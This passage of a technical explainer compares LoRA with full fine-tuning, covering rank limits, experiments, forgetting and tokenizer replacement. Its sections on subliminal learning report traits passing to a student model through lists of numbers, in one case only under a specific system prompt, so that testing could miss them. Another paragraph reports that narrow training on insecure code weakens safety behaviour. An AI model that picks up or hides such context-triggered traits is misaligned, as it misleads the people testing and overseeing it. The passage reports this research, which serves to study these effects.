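numbers in place of 16.8 million, or about 0.8%. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, but developers now usually adapt seven matrices in each layer, four in attention and three in the feed-forward part. With the dimensions of Olmo 2 7B, that makes 1.25 million trained numbers per layer and 40 million in the whole model, about 0.55% of its weights.

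The saving in computation is much smaller. Training takes six operations per weight per token, and LoRA skips only the two that calculate how to change a frozen weight. Thinking Machines therefore estimates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) maintain in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that LoRA adds operations instead. The operation count supports Thinking Machines' estimate, and Hu and colleagues measured a 25% speedup on GPT-3, although LoRA's many small extra multiplications can use a processor inefficiently.

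### What a rank limit excludes

Any change to a matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, called its singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top} + \sigma_3u_3v_3^{\top} + \dots$$

Each piece measures how far the input points in one direction, $v_i$, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, $u_i$, to the output. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the piece's strength, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The rank is the number of pieces with nonzero strength, so a LoRA update of rank 16 has at most 16.

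Even a single piece can affect nearly everything the matrix does. In this example $W_0$ passes its input through unchanged, and the scaling factor is 1:

$$W_0 + BA = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\2&3&2\\-1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

All nine entries have changed. The input $(1, 0, 0)$ used to give $(1, 0, 0)$ and now gives $(2, 2, -1)$. The input $(0, 3, 1)$ now gives $(4, 11, -3)$. The output changes for every input whose entries do not add up to zero, but the change is always a multiple of $(1, 2, -1)$. A rank-1 update can't shift the outputs for two inputs in unrelated directions.

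Suppose the ideal change has singular values of 10, 3 and 1. The best rank-1 version keeps the first piece and captures 100 of the 110 units of squared strength, or 91%. In general, the squared error of the best rank-$r$ version is the sum of the squares it leaves out:

$$\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \sigma_{r+2}^2 + \dots$$

More training data can't remove this error, as *AdapterTune* (2026) points out for adapters in image models. The error is largest when the pieces are equally strong. For example, adding a layer's input to its output is a very simple change, but its matrix has 4,096 singular values of 1, so rank 16 captures 0.4% of it. Rank therefore limits the number of independent directions in a change, which is different from the change's size or complexity.

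The size of a singular value can also be a poor guide to how much that piece of the update matters for a task. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) considers an update whose strongest piece responds to a direction that never occurs in the task, while a weaker piece affects nearly every input. A rank-one approximation that kept the strongest piece would have no effect on the task. The paper therefore weights the pieces by how much they change attention on the task's own inputs, and proves upper and lower limits on the error at each rank. With one plausible choice of settings, the constants in these limits differ by a factor of about 20,000, so the theory is more useful for explaining which directions matter than for choosing a rank.

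Developers can exceed the rank limit by training an update, merging it into the weights and then training another. Four rounds at rank 16 can add up to a change of rank 64, or less if the updates share directions. Developers then have to store the changed matrices in full, so they lose LoRA's storage savings.

### The hypothesis behind LoRA

LoRA grew out of an observation about how few numbers fine-tuning needs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, let all of a model's weights change, but only in a few randomly chosen combinations:

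$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the list of pretrained weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $z$ is a short list of trained numbers. The intrinsic dimension of a task is roughly how long $z$ must be to get good results. By training only 200 numbers, the language model RoBERTa reached 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance at recognising paraphrases. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

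This inspired Hu and colleagues to propose a second hypothesis, that the change to each matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". The second hypothesis doesn't follow from the first, because a random combination of weight changes usually has full rank in every matrix, even when only 200 numbers control it. Conversely, a rank-16 LoRA update of a large model has millions of trained numbers. So they tested the second hypothesis directly on GPT-3. When they adapted the query and value matrices, rank 1 scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries and rank 64 scored 73.5%. When they adapted only the query matrices, rank 1 was slightly too low. They did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and gave the example of one in a language the model had not seen in pretraining.

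Hu and colleagues also compared one trained update with the original GPT-3 matrix. In the directions where the update acted, it had a strength of 6.91, about 21 times the original matrix's 0.32. In random directions, the original matrix had a strength of 0.02. They concluded that LoRA may amplify features that the model had learned but hardly used. This would explain why a low rank is enough, and why it might not be enough when the model did not learn the feature in pretraining. Other models probably fit this explanation less neatly. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) reports that LoRA often adds strong directions unlike any single direction in the original matrix.

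A low rank can also be enough when the dataset is small. If the layers before an adapted matrix stay frozen, the matrix receives the same input vectors throughout training. Let $H$ be the matrix with those vectors as its columns. Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* that an update $T$ then affects the training error only through the product $TH$. A hundred tokens give at most 100 input directions, so an update of rank 100 can do anything on those tokens that a full-rank update can. But most real datasets have enough tokens to fill all 4,096 directions, so the argument puts no useful limit on the rank they need.

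Low rank may partly result from the training method. Developers often use weight decay, which pulls the trained numbers towards zero. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, fine-tuned full matrices on a sentiment-classification task with and without an equivalent penalty. The solution had a rank of up to 749 without the penalty, 5 with a moderate one and 1 with a strong one. So ordinary full fine-tuning may not find a low-rank solution even when one exists. A strong penalty also makes the solution fit the data less closely, so these ranks don't show what rank the task needed.

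### Which targets an adapted model can match

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, asked what rank would let an adapted network reproduce a given target network exactly. They began with a frozen network of $L$ layers that only multiplies matrices. Suppose the target is a single matrix, and $E$ is the difference between it and the product of the frozen matrices. With an update of rank $R$ in every layer, the smallest possible error is

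$$\sigma_{RL+1}(E)$$

The ranks of the updates to separate layers add up. With 32 layers, rank-16 updates can correct the 512 largest components of the difference between the model and the target, and rank-128 updates can match any target of width 4,096.

Real networks also have non-linear steps between the matrices. For a fully connected network, one without attention, Zeng and Lee prove that an exact match is possible when

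$$R \geq \text{width} \times \frac{\text{depth of target}}{\text{depth of frozen network}}$$

A frozen network of 32 layers and width 4,096 could match any 4-layer network of that width using LoRA at rank 512, even if the frozen weights are random. LoRA would train about 134 million numbers, twice as many as the target has, so it could practically build the target from scratch. In the proof, Zeng and Lee set the biases (constants added to a layer's outputs) so high that most of the frozen network's non-linear steps have no effect. The theorem therefore doesn't account for anything useful that the frozen network learned in pretraining, though the required rank can be much lower when the two networks are already similar.

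"The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation" proves that a frozen transformer can match any target transformer of the same size if the updates have a rank of half the embedding size. At width 4,096 that rank is 2,048, far above what people use. An update of that rank to a square matrix has $2{,}048 \times 8{,}192$ trained parameters, exactly as many as the matrix itself, so LoRA no longer reduces the number of parameters to train in that matrix.

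The theorems rest on several assumptions. Certain matrices must be invertible, which random matrices almost always are. The biases must be trainable, but standard LoRA freezes them, and many current models have none. The transformer result also leaves out skip connections, which practical transformers rely on to add a layer's input to its output. And the target must have the same number of transformer layers and width as the frozen model, so the result does not cover changing either.

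### Why training may miss the solution

Zeng and Lee prove that suitable updates exist, but training has to find them by small steps from $BA = 0$. It can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step increases the error even though a much better solution exists. An update that fits the training data may also do badly on new examples.

*LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) proves that bad local minima are absent under certain conditions. The main one is that fine-tuning changes the model so little that its outputs depend almost linearly on the weights. For $N$ examples with $K$ outputs each, the rank must satisfy

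$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} > KN$$

With 10,000 examples and a single output, this condition requires rank 141. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens has that many outputs, so 100 predicted tokens would require rank 4,480, more than a matrix of width 4,096 can have. Developers routinely succeed at much lower ranks, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Kim and colleagues prove, without using the linear approximation, that training ends either at the best solution or at a bad one with high rank and large values. Training tends to avoid the bad solutions because LoRA starts at zero and weight decay keeps the values small. A developer would also notice if training did reach one, because the model would do badly on new examples. But they assume that a good low-rank solution exists and that the error curves upwards around it in a well-behaved way.

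A higher rank than the solution needs can make training easier. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) gives a condition that rules out bad local minima:

$$\frac{r}{r_\star} > \left(\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $r_\star$ is the rank of the best solution, and $\delta$ measures how much the error's curvature varies between directions, from 0 (no variation) towards 1. If the best solution has rank 8, the chosen rank must be above 32 when $\delta$ is 0.5 and above 512 when $\delta$ is 0.8. Better-conditioned data lowers $\delta$, so a lower rank can be enough. If a rank-8 adapter fails, the developer can't tell from the failure alone whether it lacked capacity or was hard to train.

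### Counting bits

Thinking Machines estimate LoRA's capacity by comparing the amount of information in the training signal with the number of trained parameters. In the kind of reinforcement learning they studied, the model tries to solve a problem and receives one reward at the end. The algorithm calculates the change to the weights that would make the attempt more likely, then multiplies it by the advantage, a number for how much better the attempt did than others. Only the advantage depends on the reward. If $g$ is the resulting update and $R$ is the unknown rule that assigns rewards, then

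$$I(g; R) \leq H(\text{advantage})$$

The update can't contain more information about the rule than the advantage does. For an answer that is simply right or wrong, that is about one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. In one experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion weights made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems:

$$10{,}000 \times 32 = 320{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters. Earlier experiments on artificial data suggest that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold roughly 6 million bits, nearly 20 times as many as the rewards supplied. Thinking Machines did find that rank 1 was enough in this setting.

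Supervised fine-tuning supplies more information, because the model learns from every token of an example answer. Language models typically need about one extra bit per token to predict a text exactly. By the same rough measure, the 40-million-number adapter in the Olmo example could memorise about 80 million tokens. That probably understates how much text it can usefully learn from, since a model can learn a general skill without memorising its examples. But continued pretraining often uses tens of billions of tokens, far beyond this.

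In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small an adapter can be. Their method, TinyLoRA, combines a matrix's strongest directions in fixed random ways and trains only a few numbers, shared across many matrices, that control those combinations. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights from 76% to 91% on school mathematics problems, while supervised training of the same numbers reached 83%. This fits the argument that supervised learning needs more capacity, but some of the gain may come from something simpler than better reasoning. The same model starts at 88% in another of their comparisons, so test settings such as the answer format may matter a good deal. They also mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the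 score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 numbers and to 55.2 with full fine-tuning.

Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, too little to store a method for solving mathematics problems, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the base model. Counting bits shows whether an adapter has room for what training supplies, but not whether the base model has the knowledge the task requires. It also ignores the form of the change. Adding a layer's input to its output takes very little information to describe, but no low-rank update to that layer can do it.

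### What LoRA can reach

Neither LoRA, at any rank, nor full fine-tuning can change design choices that are not values in a matrix. For example, neither can make a layer with a sliding window attend to tokens before the window. The reverse is easier, since a layer that can attend to the whole text can learn to concentrate on nearby tokens. A developer can first replace the attention mechanism and then use LoRA to help repair the model, as some conversions do.

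Other parts stay fixed only because developers usually leave them out of training. Developers can put adapters on the embedding table and output matrix, or train both in full. They can also train the normalisation multipliers directly, since these are few. In the table, "by construction" means no LoRA update can change the choice, and "by default" means standard LoRA doesn't change it but a developer can easily include it in training.

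| Design choice | With standard LoRA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Fixed by construction | An update has the same size as its matrix, so it can't add or remove rows |
| Number of layers and their widths | Fixed by construction | Updates attach to existing matrices and keep their dimensions |
| Type of attention | Fixed by construction | Windows and shared keys and values belong to the model's structure |
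| Embeddings and output matrix | Fixed by default | Developers usually adapt only the matrices inside the layers |
| Normalisation multipliers and biases | Fixed by default | Developers can train them alongside the adapter |
| Behaviour and style | Can change | Small updates are often enough, especially with reinforcement learning |
| Skills the base model has in a weak form | Can change | An update can amplify directions that the model hardly used |
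| Knowledge | Can change in part | Capacity limits how many facts an adapter can add, and knowledge it suppresses may return |

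## Experiments comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning

There are mathematical limits on what LoRA can change. To find out how often those limits matter, researchers have fine-tuned the same model on the same data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Some found LoRA clearly worse and others found no difference. Differences in how much data they used and how carefully they chose the learning rate explain most of the disagreement.

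### Billions of tokens of code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on programming and on mathematics, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. For instruction tuning, they used 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers or 103 million tokens of mathematical ones, with up to 16 passes over the data. They applied LoRA to all the matrices in each layer, at ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and searched for a good learning rate for each method.

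The table shows the highest share of problems each method solved on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Instruction tuning on code | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Instruction tuning on mathematics | 64.2% | 63.4% |

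In continued pretraining, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the data grew. On code, it needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match full fine-tuning on 4 billion. In instruction tuning, rank 256 was enough to match full fine-tuning, but commonly used ranks were not always enough. After four passes through the programming questions, LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. On mathematics, it reached 62.4% at rank 64. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is.

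The rough estimate from the previous section (two bits per trained number, one bit per token) explains part of this. A rank-256 adapter for this model has about 640 million trained numbers, so it could memorise about 1.3 billion tokens. Continued pretraining used far more tokens than that, and instruction tuning used far fewer. But the estimate doesn't explain the rank-64 result on the programming questions, where the adapter could memorise more than four times the dataset and still performed well below full fine-tuning.

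LoRA also preserved more of the model's existing abilities, which Biderman and colleagues measured with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. After continued pretraining on code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% and the rank-256 LoRA model 61.7%. After continued pretraining on mathematics, the two models scored almost the same, 61.3% and 61.6%, perhaps because the mathematical web pages used for training contain a lot of ordinary English.

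A model that learns less would probably forget less, so the researchers also compared models that had learned about equally well. On code, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning for the same programming score. In instruction tuning on mathematics, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. LoRA therefore doesn't always protect old abilities better than full fine-tuning, although on code it protected them more than two standard techniques, weight decay and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a model during training).

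Biderman and colleagues then counted how many directions it took to account for 90% of each weight change that full fine-tuning on code had produced. After only 250 million tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it rose with further training. This could mean that code needs a high-rank update, but many of these directions may do nothing useful, because adding even a little random noise to a matrix also produces a high-rank change. The researchers acknowledge that a low-rank solution might exist that full fine-tuning doesn't normally find. Kim and colleagues showed that full fine-tuning can reach very different ranks on the same task depending on weight decay.

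### Smaller datasets and reinforcement learning

Researchers at the company Thinking Machines tested when LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning. They varied the rank from 1 to 512 and chose a learning rate separately for each setting. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two post-training datasets, one for instruction following and one for reasoning. They measured how well the models predicted the text instead of using test scores, which are noisier.

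High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at almost the same rate. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then slowed down, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. After that, each further improvement took more training. These results mostly agree with those of Biderman and colleagues, who had found that even rank 256 was too low for the amount of data in continued pretraining, but that low ranks could match full fine-tuning on a mixed instruction dataset.

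Rank 1 was enough in the reinforcement learning experiment from the previous section. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-weight Qwen 3 model, LoRA at several ranks and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically. With both methods, the model produced longer reasoning in which it checked and corrected its work. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide for users of its fine-tuning service, treats the two methods as equivalent for reinforcement learning and small supervised datasets, but treats LoRA as worse for larger supervised datasets.

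The results still conflict on whether LoRA learns as much from each example as full fine-tuning. In the mathematics instruction tuning by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA needed eight passes through the data to reach its best score, and full fine-tuning beat that score after two. Thinking Machines found no such difference, but they used newer models, a single pass through the data and a different measure of success, any of which could explain the conflict.

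### Settings that can decide the result

A comparison can easily be unfair to LoRA because the best settings for full fine-tuning don't suit it. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. They have no good theoretical explanation for the difference.

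The choice of layers also matters. Many people followed Hu and colleagues in adapting only attention. Thinking Machines compared two adapters of nearly the same size, a rank-256 adapter on attention (250 million trained parameters) and a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward parts (240 million). The feed-forward adapter learned better, and adding attention to it didn't help. Poor adapter placement may partly explain some of the early results against LoRA, though Biderman and colleagues had adapted every layer in full.

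Batch size is the number of examples a model processes before each change to its weights. When Thinking Machines trained on a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batches got larger. A higher rank didn't help, so the adapter's limited capacity was not the cause. The likely cause is that training two matrices whose product forms the update is harder than training one matrix directly. Both methods did best with small batches, so developers can mostly avoid the problem by using them.

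*LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) tests this explanation more cleanly, using small image models. When the rank equals a square matrix's width, LoRA can produce any change that full fine-tuning can. On one of these models, full fine-tuning still did better in every run, even when LoRA had three times that rank and the learning rate was chosen separately for each method. The rank limit can't explain that gap. It isn't clear whether the gap would also appear in large language models, where Thinking Machines found no consistent difference between high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning.

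The learning rate may also explain many reported improvements on LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compares ten versions of the method. With a well-chosen rate for each, they all scored about 37% on common-sense reasoning with a small Gemma model. One of them, LoRA-GA, needed a rate less than a tenth of the usual one. If all ten had been tested at a single rate, some would have looked much better than others.

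### Fifteen runs for each method

Random variation can also make one method look better, and many comparisons run each method once. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, 2026) ran most of their comparisons 15 times. They trained two models of 400 million weights to classify users' requests as safe or unsafe, using about 29,000 examples. One is an encoder, which reads the whole request in both directions, and the other is a decoder, which reads from left to right like the models described so far.

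They first used the learning rates from Biderman and colleagues, with LoRA's ten times as high as full fine-tuning's. On the encoder, full fine-tuning averaged 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap, because ten of the 15 LoRA runs did worse than the worst fully fine-tuned run. The gap was similar on the decoder.

The researchers then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder. Each method did best at a quarter of its original rate, so the ten-to-one ratio between the rates stayed the same. But on the examples used for this search, the higher rate had lowered full fine-tuning's score by only 0.2 points and LoRA's by 3.4. With the better rates and 15 new runs for each method, LoRA averaged 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, well within the two-point margin the researchers had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent. The borrowed rate may have been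 too high because their adapters multiplied the update by 16, while those of Biderman and colleagues multiplied it by 2.

The output a model is trained to write can matter as much as the fine-tuning method. Alderete and colleagues trained the decoder to add one sentence explaining its verdict. LoRA's accuracy rose by 4.0 points and full fine-tuning's by 1.3, which left the two level, although the researchers had expected the longer answer to be harder for LoRA. Adding a sentence of the same length with no relevant content brought no improvement. However, they did not search for better learning rates for the decoder, so the explanations may partly have made up for a poor learning rate.

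The experiment used small models and a single task, but it shows that a gap of two points can come entirely from the learning rate. Earlier comparisons often reported gaps of about that size. Alderete and colleagues cite one in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning over more than 100 tasks. The nine-point gap in continued pretraining on mathematics is much harder to explain this way, particularly because Biderman and colleagues had searched for good learning rates.

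### Intruder dimensions

Two models can score the same on a task and still differ in what they have lost. Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for this difference in the weights. They split each matrix, before and after fine-tuning, into the simple pieces described in the previous section and compared the directions. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the original directions. LoRA often added what they call an intruder dimension, a strong new direction that resembled none of the original ones.

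To count these, they take the ten strongest directions in the fine-tuned matrix. They compare each one, $y_j$, with every direction $x_i$ in the original, using the cosine of the angle between them. This is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. A direction is an intruder if even its closest match falls below a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\max_i \left|\cos(y_j, x_i)\right| < \epsilon$$

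The model's count is the total over all its matrices. A new direction can be unlike every original direction even though, in a square matrix of width 4,096, the 4,096 originals together span the whole space. If the new direction is an even mixture of them all, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{4{,}096}$, or about 0.016.

Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the Llama 2 models that Biderman and colleagues had fine-tuned, along with smaller RoBERTa models. In Llama 2, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 when trained on mathematics.

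Models with more intruders had forgotten more of their pretraining, but this alone doesn't show that the intruders were responsible. So the researchers weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix after training:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix, $\Delta W$ is the change from fine-tuning and $\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$ is the intruder. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics at rank 256, a $\lambda$ of 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. When the researchers instead weakened an original direction of similar strength, forgetting got worse. The intruders were therefore causing much of the forgetting.

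This explains how models with equal scores can still differ. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six classification tasks with both methods. The two reached about the same accuracy, and LoRA usually forgot less. But at a high learning rate, LoRA produced many more intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning did. The setting $\alpha$, which scales the update, had a similar effect. When $\alpha$ was fixed at 8 instead of set to twice the rank, the models did equally well on their tasks but forgot considerably more.

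### When an update becomes too strong

Full fine-tuning moves the weights in many directions, so it can change them a great deal without making any single new direction strong. Suppose two updates each have a total squared strength of 100, spread evenly over their directions. Each direction has a strength of 2.5 in an update with 16 directions, but only about 0.22 in an update with 2,000.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong a direction must be to become an intruder. Their condition is

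$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\sigma_1(BA) > \bar{\theta}$$

The left side is the strength of the strongest piece of the LoRA update. The threshold $\bar{\theta}$ depends only on the original matrix, so a developer can calculate it before training. In the example, a threshold of 1 would make the 16 directions intruders, but not the 2,000.

Xie and Alanwar checked the condition on 18 adapters for seven models. It predicted the threshold to within a factor of two in 82% of the layers, but a single well-chosen guess for each adapter did as well, because the thresholds within an adapter are similar. The condition also worked well for distinguishing layers with intruders from layers without them, which is stronger evidence for it. It also worked for Mamba, a model that doesn't use attention.

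Forgetting depends less on how far an update moves the weights than on which layers it pushes over the threshold. When Xie and Alanwar made the updates equally large, layers past the threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. At rank 256, 91% of the adapted layers in a Mistral model had intruders, but none did in OLMo 2. The researchers also used the thresholds to limit the strength of the update in each layer, which cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model without making the model worse at its new task.

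### Hidden traits in lists of numbers

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that the training data never mentions, even when the model stays close to its base. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes a clear example. The researchers told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those lists, and it developed a preference for owls. The effect is strongest when both models start from the same base model.

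Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. They trained each student on 10,000 lists, varying the LoRA rank. With a teacher that preferred wolves, the student named wolves 9% of the time before training, and after training it did so 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning didn't pass on the preference at all.

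Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend heavily on context. Some students received the instruction "You are ChatGPT" throughout training. One of these, a rank-8 student, named wolves 98% of the time when tested with the same instruction, but less than 1% of the time with the default instruction for Qwen, the model the researchers used. A developer could therefore test a student thoroughly and still miss the trait.

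But the learning rate also distorted this comparison. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for all ranks, although low ranks need a higher one with their scaling of the update. When Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) chose a separate rate for each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the weak results at low ranks disappeared. After training on about 26,000 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. So the trait does transfer more easily with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and most easily at the lowest rank.

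Feng and colleagues think this is because LoRA restricts the update, so they tried restricting it in other ways. With 10,000 lists, a rank-256 student barely picked up the trait. When they penalised large weights in the adapter, it picked up the trait at least about as strongly as a rank-8 student. More lists also strengthened the effect. LoRA isn't essential to it, since full fine-tuning also produced it, though with far more lists than rank 2 needed.

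A possible explanation is that the teacher's preference affects the numbers slightly but consistently. A student with little freedom to change can best imitate the lists by adopting the preference itself, which is one simple change, while a student with more freedom can fit the lists in other ways. This explanation fits Nief and colleagues' finding that, at ranks below 64, the strongest direction in the adapter was enough to produce most of the effect. It also fits the finding in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) that students adapted only in the first half of their layers picked up five traits more strongly than students adapted in all layers.

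The way researchers measure a trait also affects how strongly it seems to depend on LoRA rank. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on lists of numbers also became more likely to produce pictures of the teacher's favourite subject. The researchers measured the probability of the favoured answer instead of counting how often the student gave it. On average, this probability rose about 48-fold at rank 8 and 31-fold at rank 256, a much smaller drop between ranks than the counts would suggest. Fully fine-tuned students also drew cats more often than the original model.

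### Staying close to the base model

Whether staying close to the base model helps depends on what a developer wants to change. A small update is an advantage if the model is sound and only needs a different tone or output format. He and colleagues point to research in which instruction tuning with LoRA altered next-token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did. With LoRA, the model keeps more of its other abilities, and the developer can remove the adapter if something goes wrong.

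A small update can still affect behaviour on many subjects and weaken a model's safety training. One reason may be that the base model already contains a direction for the behaviour. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studies Qwen 2.5 models trained on insecure code, which is narrow training that can make a model misbehave generally. LoRA concentrated its changes along a direction already associated with misbehaviour, at 3.7 times the rate expected by chance, while full fine-tuning moved the weights the opposite way along that direction. Limiting the size of an update therefore doesn't guarantee that its effects stay narrow, although Feng and colleagues mention other work in which a penalty for departing from the original model did keep them narrow.

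If the flaw is in the base model's knowledge, LoRA's tendency to stay close to that model is an obstacle. A model that saw little code in pretraining needs to train on billions of tokens of it, and LoRA learned less from them than full fine-tuning did. An adapter can hide knowledge the model shouldn't have, but most of that knowledge stays in the frozen weights. Full fine-tuning is less restricted, but it also builds on the old model. Biderman and colleagues found that even after full fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of code, the singular values of the weight matrices had barely changed.

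Correcting several flaws one after another with LoRA can also increase forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. Each task added its own intruder dimensions. Although LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, here the model lost its earlier skills faster. Forgetting was worst at the lowest ranks. The researchers therefore favour keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of merging them. That works when the tasks come up separately, but a developer who wants all the corrections to apply at once still has to combine them.

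## Experiments that replace the tokenizer or the attention after pretraining

Conversion can change parts of a model that LoRA and full fine-tuning can't, such as the vocabulary and the type of attention. Developers replace the component, keep the rest of the trained weights and train the model until it works again. These experiments are the strongest evidence that design choices made before pretraining can be changed later.

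Conversion takes little compute partly because it keeps most of the weights. In Olmo 2 7B, for example, the embedding table and output matrix hold only about 11% of the weights, so replacing the tokenizer leaves the other 89% in place. The original model can also act as a teacher through distillation, in which the converted model learns to reproduce the original's outputs. The converted model learns more from these outputs than from plain text, because they give a probability for every possible next token instead of one correct answer.

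### New tokens for Ukrainian and Portuguese

A tokenizer that splits Ukrainian words into many pieces makes a model slow and expensive to use in Ukrainian. The least disruptive fix is to add new tokens and keep the old ones. Developers usually train a second tokenizer on text in the new language and add any of its tokens that the original lacks. But *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) shows that many of these tokens never get used, because byte-pair encoding applies its merges in a fixed order. If the old tokenizer already builds "information" from "inform" and "ation", it will never produce the new tokens "infor" and "mation". The paper's method instead resumes learning merges where the old tokenizer stopped, using text in the new language. The researchers added 32,000 tokens to Qwen 2.5's tokenizer for each of 70 languages. On average, their method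 fitted 9.6% more text into each token than the usual method, which left about a tenth of the new tokens unusable.

Each new token then needs an embedding. A common starting point is the average of the embeddings of its old pieces, so a new token "information" would start halfway between "inform" and "ation". A more elaborate method called FOCUS uses separate word vectors, trained on text in the new language, to find existing tokens with similar uses. It then sets

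$$e_{\text{new}} = \sum_i w_i e_i$$

where the $e_i$ are embeddings of tokens that both vocabularies share. The weights $w_i$ add up to one and are larger for more similar tokens.

In *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025) added more than 80,000 tokens for Ukrainian to Google's Gemma 3 12B, which let each token cover about 49% more text. With FOCUS alone, the model lost nearly half its score on multiple-choice questions and most of its ability to write Ukrainian. They therefore trained the new embeddings using the original model as the teacher.

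Their method compares what each word contributes to attention. The output of an attention layer at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the value vector there. The two models divide the text differently, so their positions don't correspond, but both have token boundaries at the ends of most words. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a word into two tokens and the new one keeps it whole. The word's contribution in the old model is the sum of two terms. Training adjusts the new embedding until its single term matches that sum. The comparison takes place at the twelfth of 34 layers, so the later layers don't have to run, and only the embeddings of the new tokens change.

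The table gives average scores on Ukrainian tests. The generation tests are translation and summarisation, scored by their overlap with a human-written text.

| Gemma 3 12B | Training time | Multiple choice | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | | 78.2 | 12.7 |
| New tokens, FOCUS only | | 43.0 | 2.1 |
| FOCUS, then ordinary next-token training | 7 hours | 73.8 | 8.7 |
| FOCUS, then attention matching | 7 hours | 77.3 | 11.8 |

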